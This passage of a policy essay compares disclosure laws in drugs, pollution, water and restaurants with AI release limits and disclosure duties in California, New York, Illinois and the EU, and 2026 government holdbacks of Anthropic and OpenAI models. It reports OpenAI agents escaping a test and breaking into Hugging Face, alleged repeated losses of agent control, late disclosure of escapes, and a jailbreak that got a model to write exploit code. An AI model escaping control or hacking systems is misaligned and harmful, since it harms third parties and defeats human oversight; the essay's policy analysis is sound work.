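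These percentages amount to about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so reclassifying a few drugs could noticeably change the result. Reviewers may also take longer over drugs with worrying data, in which case the drugs they approve just before the deadline would be riskier even if nobody had rushed. A 2012 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that decisions pile up just before deadlines. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli criticised the follow-up for omitting obvious confounding variables and making several clear data errors. In their own regressions, the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

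They criticize the safety result. The finding that decisions pile up near the deadline is easier to accept. A government agency with 30 days to evaluate a model would probably make many of its decisions in the last few days. It is not known whether those decisions would be worse.

### The duty to report clinical trials

A disclosure duty in the same industry had a weaker start. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials (the organisations in charge of them) to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Results are due within one year after the last participant is measured for the trial's main outcome. A detailed rule that took effect in 2017 settled which trials the law covers.

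DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9% of the trials on time (1,722 of 4,209) and 63.8% either on time or late. The median delay across the trials was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. The share of trials reported on time stopped rising in July 2018.

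Companies had about three times the odds of reporting trials on time that sponsors such as universities had, and the sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time.

The study has no comparison group, so it measures how many sponsors obeyed the law but not how much the law changed reporting. An earlier study found that sponsors reported results within a year for only 13.4% of trials, but DeVito and colleagues point out that it included trials outside the law's scope. The difference between 13.4% and 40.9% therefore doesn't measure the rule's effect. DeVito and colleagues also checked only whether results were on the registry, not their quality.

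Weak enforcement is the most likely reason for the low rate. The FDA can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each late trial, and DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019. They found no record of any fines, and the agency told them it aimed for voluntary compliance.

Little had changed by 2026. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal ones since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), a post on a blog about FDA law. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but Wicks and Clissold blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and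 unclear responsibility in most cases. DeVito and colleagues found that once a trial is overdue, a company is less likely than other sponsors ever to report its results, which fits Makary's suspicion but does not prove it.

### Factories that publish their pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory is probably the most studied disclosure law. Since 1987, American manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees have had to report their releases of listed toxic substances to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures. The law does not limit releases. Total reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA described the programme as one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment.

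Pressure from investors may have contributed to the fall, since a lower share price gives a company's managers a reason to cut emissions. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the first publication of the figures, in June 1989. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, relative to what normal market movements would predict. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

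*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) identifies a flaw in this kind of study. The EPA publishes every company's figures on the same day, so unrelated news that day can move many of their shares together. The usual calculation treats the companies' share movements as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. When Bui corrected for this for petroleum companies, she found almost no significant effect. Her correction covered only that industry, so Hamilton's average across all industries may still be right.

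Bui also doubted that disclosure caused most of the fall in emissions. Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, so she could not directly compare releases before and after disclosure, and instead compared oil refineries in places with different rules. Toxic releases fell where refineries spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, which the government limits directly, so much of the improvement was a by-product of those limits. Refineries also released less for their size in states with their own goals for reducing toxic releases. Bui concluded that disclosure probably worked mainly by giving state and local officials the data to regulate more strictly.

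Some of the reported fall may not have happened. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the plants' figures with readings from EPA pollution monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops companies reported. They also tested the data against Benford's law, which says that in many natural sets of numbers, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately.

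Errors in the inventory can also make a company look worse than it is. The news organisation ProPublica found what looked like dangerous emissions that had drawn no public outcry or enforcement, then learned that the data were wrong.

Companies may also improve what the public can see while doing little about the underlying problem. Bui describes a study in which Khanna and colleagues found that chemical companies sent more waste off site after investors reacted to their figures. Only those whose shares had fallen also cut releases on site.

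The evidence on how neighbours respond is mixed. Bui and Mayer found no effect of reported releases on house prices in Massachusetts, while Sanders found that additional inventory data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

### Water reports and restaurant grades

Disclosure has a better record with tap water. A 1996 law requires American water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of drinking water rules. Larger suppliers must mail the report to every customer. Smaller ones can use less direct methods, so they serve as a comparison group. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that among suppliers that had to mail the report, the policy cut total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

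Large and small suppliers differ in other ways besides how they deliver reports, so better equipment or staff could explain part of the gap if those improved at the same time. Suppliers can also affect whether their results count as a violation. In *Sampling Out* (2009), Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead found that some Massachusetts suppliers took more samples than the rule on coliform bacteria required. Extra clean samples lower the share that test positive, which can keep a supplier below the legal threshold. Fewer violations therefore may not always mean cleaner water, though extra sampling does not explain the whole improvement.

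Letter grades in restaurant windows are the most famous example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998, based on hygiene inspection scores. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' sales became more sensitive to hygiene. By comparing hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, they estimated that the grades reduced these admissions by 20%.

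Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more data, and the fall in illness did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so hospital admissions were unusually high and would have dropped anyway. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, and found the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties that had not changed their restaurant grading.

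Without the illness result, the main evidence that kitchens became cleaner is the inspection scores. Those scores are less convincing on their own, because inspectors may mark more generously when they know a low score will hurt a restaurant's business.

### When disclosure changes conduct

These disclosure studies measure cleaner practice, such as fewer violations or better hygiene scores, but not whether a company delayed a product launch. A restaurant with a C hygiene grade can stay open while it cleans up, and a refinery can keep running while it installs filters. Similarly, an AI developer could add safeguards and keep its launch date. Even the water study, which has the most favourable result, is evidence that disclosure can make companies more careful, but only indirect evidence that it slows releases.

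Disclosure seems most likely to change conduct when the information is simple, recipients can act on it, and someone checks its accuracy. A letter grade takes a second to read, and customers receive a mailed water report without having to look for it. A system card is long and technical, and few customers will read one. The danger levels in safety frameworks are the closest thing AI has to a grade, and anyone could understand OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber risk. But OpenAI wrote the scale and graded its own model, and another company's levels may mean something different.

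Diners can respond to a bad grade by eating elsewhere. Water customers usually cannot switch supplier, so any pressure they exerted probably came through complaints and local politics. Many AI customers can switch developers, but they have less reason to, because the harm often falls on other people. A business that buys a model with strong hacking skills may be happy with it, while the victim of an attack may never have been a customer. Bui makes the same point about factories, whose emissions do not usually make their products less useful to the buyer. AI is closer to factories than to restaurants in this respect, so officials are the most important audience for disclosure. In the earlier worked example, a moderate chance of suspension was also enough to make a company wait.

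AI meets the condition of accuracy checks least well. County inspectors award restaurant grades, but AI developers run most of their own tests and usually decide which outsiders may repeat them. A developer can choose which tests to run and how thoroughly to probe the model, much as a water supplier can choose to take extra samples. The unreported clinical trials show that penalties matter too.

Enforcement should at least be easier in AI. The FDA must track thousands of trials, many run by small organisations, whereas an AI regulator could read every report from the handful of frontier developers. These developers are also large companies with experienced staff, the kind of sponsor that complied best in the trials study. However, AI developers have sometimes been late with promised reports.

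## How release limits and disclosure duties fared as legislation

California and New York each began with a bill that would have banned dangerous releases and ended with a law that requires developers to publish and report safety information. Illinois then passed a law that also requires outside audits. This fits the common claim that companies resist direct limits more than disclosure duties, but the bills differed in many other ways, and companies also fought some disclosure duties.

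| Text | Ban on dangerous releases | Independent audit | Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes | Yearly | 72 hours | Governor's veto, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No | None | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 text | Yes | Yearly | 72 hours | Rewritten in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended text | No | None | 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
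| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | Most duties start in January 2028 |

### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. The first, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a very large model to customers or the public if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing an official's approval to release, and the state's attorney general could have sued if they judged badly. A company that was confident in its tests could have launched on its planned date. The bill would also have required developers to be able to turn off the models they control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

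OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. After Newsom vetoed it, the state's chamber of commerce thanked him and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to which models the bill covered and how it regulated them. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems do, and he worried about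 holding back innovation in a state with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He mentioned neither the ban on risky releases nor the developers' liability.

These reasons do not fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Like SB 1047, SB 53 selects models by the amount of computation used to train them (more than 10^26 operations) and does not cover small, specialised models. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom may have cared less about narrow coverage in a law that placed lighter demands on companies. The expert group he convened after the veto may also have persuaded him, since Senator Scott Wiener drew on its recommendations when he expanded the bill in July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

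The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main duties in SB 53.

- Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A large developer's report must also cover its safety assessments.
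- Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.
- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Developers may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks.

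No clause in SB 53 lets the state stop a release. The closest thing is a penalty for large developers that break their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, it has a legal duty to do so. But the duty is weak. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. The company can also rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

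OpenAI also opposed SB 53, even though the bill replaced a ban with disclosure. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Late amendments also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, a change that became important in July 2026.

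Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support and later endorsed SB 53. It said that it preferred federal rules but that AI development would not pause while Washington looked for a consensus. It also liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of detailed technical requirements, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The two bills are an imperfect test of the claim about resistance. SB 1047 would also have exposed developers to lawsuits over harm, put duties on companies that supply computing power, and created a new state board. A developer could have accepted the ban on dangerous releases and still opposed the bill for any of these reasons. Newsom also spent the year between the bills collecting expert advice.

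### New York removes its ban

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its original text barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this ban first among the differences between the act and SB 53. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, calling such duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks.

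Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it the following year. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that much of the new text copies SB 53, sometimes almost word for word.

Besides removing the ban, the amendments dropped the annual audit and the act's own protections for whistleblowers, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The ban was presumably not the only obstacle, because the audit and the whistleblower protections, which both help outsiders learn about risks, would otherwise have survived. Their removal is consistent with the prediction in *Silent Updates* that companies will resist disclosure duties that expose them to audits.

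The amendments also added some disclosure requirements. Developers must now publish a report with each new model, and large ones must send the regulator regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must tell the regulator within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York kept the reports that companies write themselves but dropped the independent check on them.

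Besides resistance, another possible explanation is that New York wanted its law to match California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes lawyers' concern that companies operating nationally would face a patchwork of state rules. Copying California would avoid that, but California had no ban and no audit, so New York would have had to drop both, whatever anyone thought of those clauses.

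One small direct limit remains in New York. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a statement of its corporate names, addresses, owners and contacts and paying a fee. The statement doesn't cover the model's dangers, so the requirement would delay only a company that failed to file it or pay the fee. The regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, may also add rules, including more reporting duties. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

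### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. From January 2028, the auditor will check whether a large developer follows the law and its own safety framework, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the results, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

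Developers run most of their own tests, which is one of the main weaknesses of AI disclosure. Audits address this weakness, but they do not control when a model is released. If an auditor finds in March that a company broke its framework when it released a model in October, customers have already been using the model for five months. The act requires each framework to describe how the company reviews and approves deployments, but the company runs that process itself. The prospect of an unfavourable audit could make managers follow it more carefully.

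Illinois's SB 315 does not fit the simple version of the claim about resistance. It is stricter than California's law, yet it passed with votes from both parties and support from AI safety groups and parts of the industry. Just over three months earlier, New York had dropped an audit requirement similar to the one in SB 315. Companies may have become more comfortable with audits by the summer, or they may have minded them less because the audits were almost 18 months away and Congress might override the state law before then.

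### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act includes both release limits and disclosure duties. It limits release directly, because a company must show that a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, meets detailed requirements before selling it. The duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, are closer to disclosure. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess serious risks and report incidents.

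In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to postpone both sets of duties by two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began that August. But in November it proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The resulting law, the Omnibus of 2026, moved most of them from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

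The companies asked for relief from both disclosure duties and limits on sales, but won a delay only to the limits. This is some evidence that direct limits are harder to keep in place than disclosure duties. However, the technical standards that companies needed to prove compliance were also late, so the Commission had a practical reason to postpone the high-risk duties regardless of what the industry wanted. Those duties also depend on what a system is used for, such as hiring or lending, so delaying them has little direct effect on when a developer releases a new frontier model.

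### Opposition to disclosure laws

The AI industry has also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the political fund Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. But the act still banned dangerous releases then, so the campaign against him is poor evidence of how much the industry would spend to defeat a bill that only required disclosure.

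SB 53 is a clearer case because it never contained such a ban. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, its signing ended a years-long lobbying battle, and the law immediately became a top target in Washington. Opponents there want federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have blocked many disclosure duties and direct limits. According to Cooley, the White House was again urging Congress to override state AI laws in March 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes this opposition to concern that overregulation would discourage AI development.

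State politicians also have a financial reason to avoid upsetting the industry. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about 90% of all venture capital in the country, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Half of it involved two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A governor who depends on this money might weaken a bill even without lobbying. This concern would apply to both release limits and disclosure duties, but a ban on releases threatens a company's income more directly than a reporting duty does.

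By 2026 OpenAI supported some binding rules. On 2 June it published a plan for a federal law that would copy the Californian, New York and Illinois measures and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The plan would give developers one set of rules, but it would also stop a state from going further, for instance by restoring the ban that New York removed. OpenAI could support disclosure in this form and still strongly oppose direct limits.

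In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, points out that the company had opposed the law. The timing suggests that the breach was a major reason for the change. A company facing investigations benefits from looking cooperative, and a tougher law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

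Anthropic accepted binding disclosure earlier. In January 2026 Amodei still wanted government to "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done", but by the autumn he was asking for a legal waiting period. Frazier (2026) quotes the January line with approval in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. Amodei says the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act protect smaller companies, but Frazier notes that startups dispute this and expect higher compliance costs anyway.

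The evidence suggests that release limits met somewhat more resistance than disclosure duties. Neither American ban on dangerous releases survived, and developers endorsed disclosure more readily. But OpenAI fought SB 53 even though the bill contained no ban, and provisions that give outsiders an independent view, such as audits and whistleblower protections, were nearly as vulnerable as the bans.

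### What SB 53 has produced

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes its purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53's supporters did not design it mainly to delay releases.

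The most visible result of SB 53 is the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published. Each company already had a voluntary framework before the law. SB 53 added the possibility of a fine for ignoring one.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute illustrates that rules companies write for themselves are hard to enforce when they are vague.

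Incident reports are less visible. They are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services' first anonymised public summary is not due until 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported, or whether they reported the ones they should have. Early in the year the office had not yet released its official reporting system, so companies had to use contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. The 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, but the law does not define "discover".

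SB 53 did not cover the most serious incident of its first year, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but that requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Wiener called the gap a mistake. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the breach public anyway, but under the same rules a similar breach could stay secret if the victim never noticed it.

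There may be many similar incidents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company had recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, the state learned of most of these incidents by investigating, and the reporting law contributed little. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that AI companies have often disclosed agent escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

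SB 53 is not known to have delayed any release, and its design makes a delay unlikely. Like a system card, the transparency report can appear on launch day, too late to affect that release. Companies send the summaries about internal use every three months, regardless of what they are about to release, to an office that cannot stop a launch. If the law led a company to spend an extra week on testing, outsiders would probably not notice.

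By September 2026, the lawmakers who wrote the three state laws wanted more than disclosure. Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech (who wrote the Illinois act) asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint limit on their pace, with independent verification, though their proposal had no legal force. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they said that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act, and that the agreement should not replace legislation.

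California's lawsuit might slow OpenAI more than SB 53 has. The complaint's caption cites much older state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not SB 53. The attorney general wants financial penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. If a judge grants a specific order, OpenAI might have to stop some training or testing until it has better safeguards, which could delay the models that depend on that work.

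## Releases that governments held back

California and New York gave up on banning dangerous releases, but in June 2026 the Trump administration held back two companies' models without a new law. It ordered Anthropic to restrict two models that people were already using, and it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one model. In Europe, one regulator's order and several companies' caution about privacy and competition law have kept AI products from users for weeks or months.

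### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic had voluntarily restricted the earlier Mythos Preview in a similar way.

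On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, though Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the definition excludes lawful residents. Commerce threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

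The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had told the company verbally about a possible jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The company's first statement had mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which made the finding sound a little milder than it was.

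Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company also warned that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

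Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body, carries out such assessments. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the testers' agreement makes the government's case for an emergency order look weaker. Officials may have had other evidence, but they did not publish it.

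The government's motives are also in doubt. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed the company's own warnings, arguing that a developer who keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect the government to believe it. Girnus has a point, because a company that publicly stresses its model's dangers may attract a restriction that a rival with a similar model avoids by disclosing less.

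### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second allows Commerce to tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

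The main legal objection is that users of Fable 5 never receive the model. They send prompts and get replies, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked this power. Another objection is that the second power concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons.

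The Commerce Department could reply that access lets foreign developers copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument is enough, because export rules exclude the machine-readable form of a program from the relevant control even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct the original code from it.

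Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Four members of the House had already written to Commerce to ask whether other models had the same abilities, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what would persuade it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The last question matters in practice because a company cannot work towards ending a suspension without knowing what would end it.

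### How access returned

On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners, American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. Foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic could use it again too. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Commerce wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for 19.

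The main repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Since Opus 4.8 had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, the repair probably did little to stop attackers from finding them.

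Anthropic also promised changes that could matter more for later models. It would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quickly report serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft considers how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily it can be turned into an attack or found by others. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead described the two weeks of talks as work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

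Anthropic obeyed the order at once, but the evidence that the order held back a dangerous model is weak. It did produce a narrow fix and closer cooperation, though Anthropic might have agreed to both without a shutdown. The order more clearly affected defenders. Mythos 5 had been released only to them, and they lost access to it for two weeks.

The order also covered internal use, which most proposed release limits do not. Anthropic needed a licence before its foreign employees could work with either model, so the order could have slowed research on the next model if it had lasted longer.

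### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary scheme

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day some defenders regained access to Mythos 5. It first released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had requested this limit. Bloomberg reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Stack. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July (Techopedia, *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*, 2026).

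Many reports linked this delay to the executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. A nearly identical draft had been ready in May, but the White House abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary three-step scheme.

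1. Officials run classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order does not set a waiting period before public release. Its 30 days come before the partners get the model, although Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes them as a review before the public launch. The agencies also had until the start of August to finish the scheme, so OpenAI was following a process that was not yet in place. During OpenAI's preview, CAISI ran further tests and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

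OpenAI complied but objected publicly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that chief executive Sam Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and foreign partners. This argument is stronger than a complaint about lost sales, because officials are likely to pick organisations they already know and leave out the small hospitals and volunteer programmers who may need the help most.

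It is unclear how much say the officials had in choosing the partners. In its announcement, OpenAI says only that it shared the partners' names. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A White House official denied giving any approval, told Axios that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", and cited the executive order as a bar on mandatory licensing. But the relevant section says only that it does not itself authorise licensing. The order does not stop Commerce from demanding a licence under another law, and Commerce demanded one from Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

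It is hard to call OpenAI's decision entirely voluntary, because the company had just seen Kessler's bureau use one of its tools for limiting models on a competitor. Kessler later told Congress that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they do not follow the route set out in the order.

The delay was at most 13 days, and some of it might have happened even without a government request. OpenAI did not say when it would otherwise have launched the model publicly, and in its announcement it also gave its own reasons for a phased release: the model was much more capable than its predecessor, benchmarks could miss some uses, and the company wanted to see whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. Axios reported more testing and meetings but did not report that they uncovered any flaws. OpenAI had already judged the model to be below its highest level of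 cyber risk, so there is little sign that the delay prevented a disaster, though a short trial with real users was a reasonable way to find problems.

### Later launches in Europe

Europe offers a clearer baseline for some delays, because the same product was available elsewhere. The table adds the two American cases for comparison.

| Product | Who had to wait | Gap | Law involved | Who decided |
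|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Users in Italy | 28 days | EU data protection law (GDPR) | Italy's regulator, by order |
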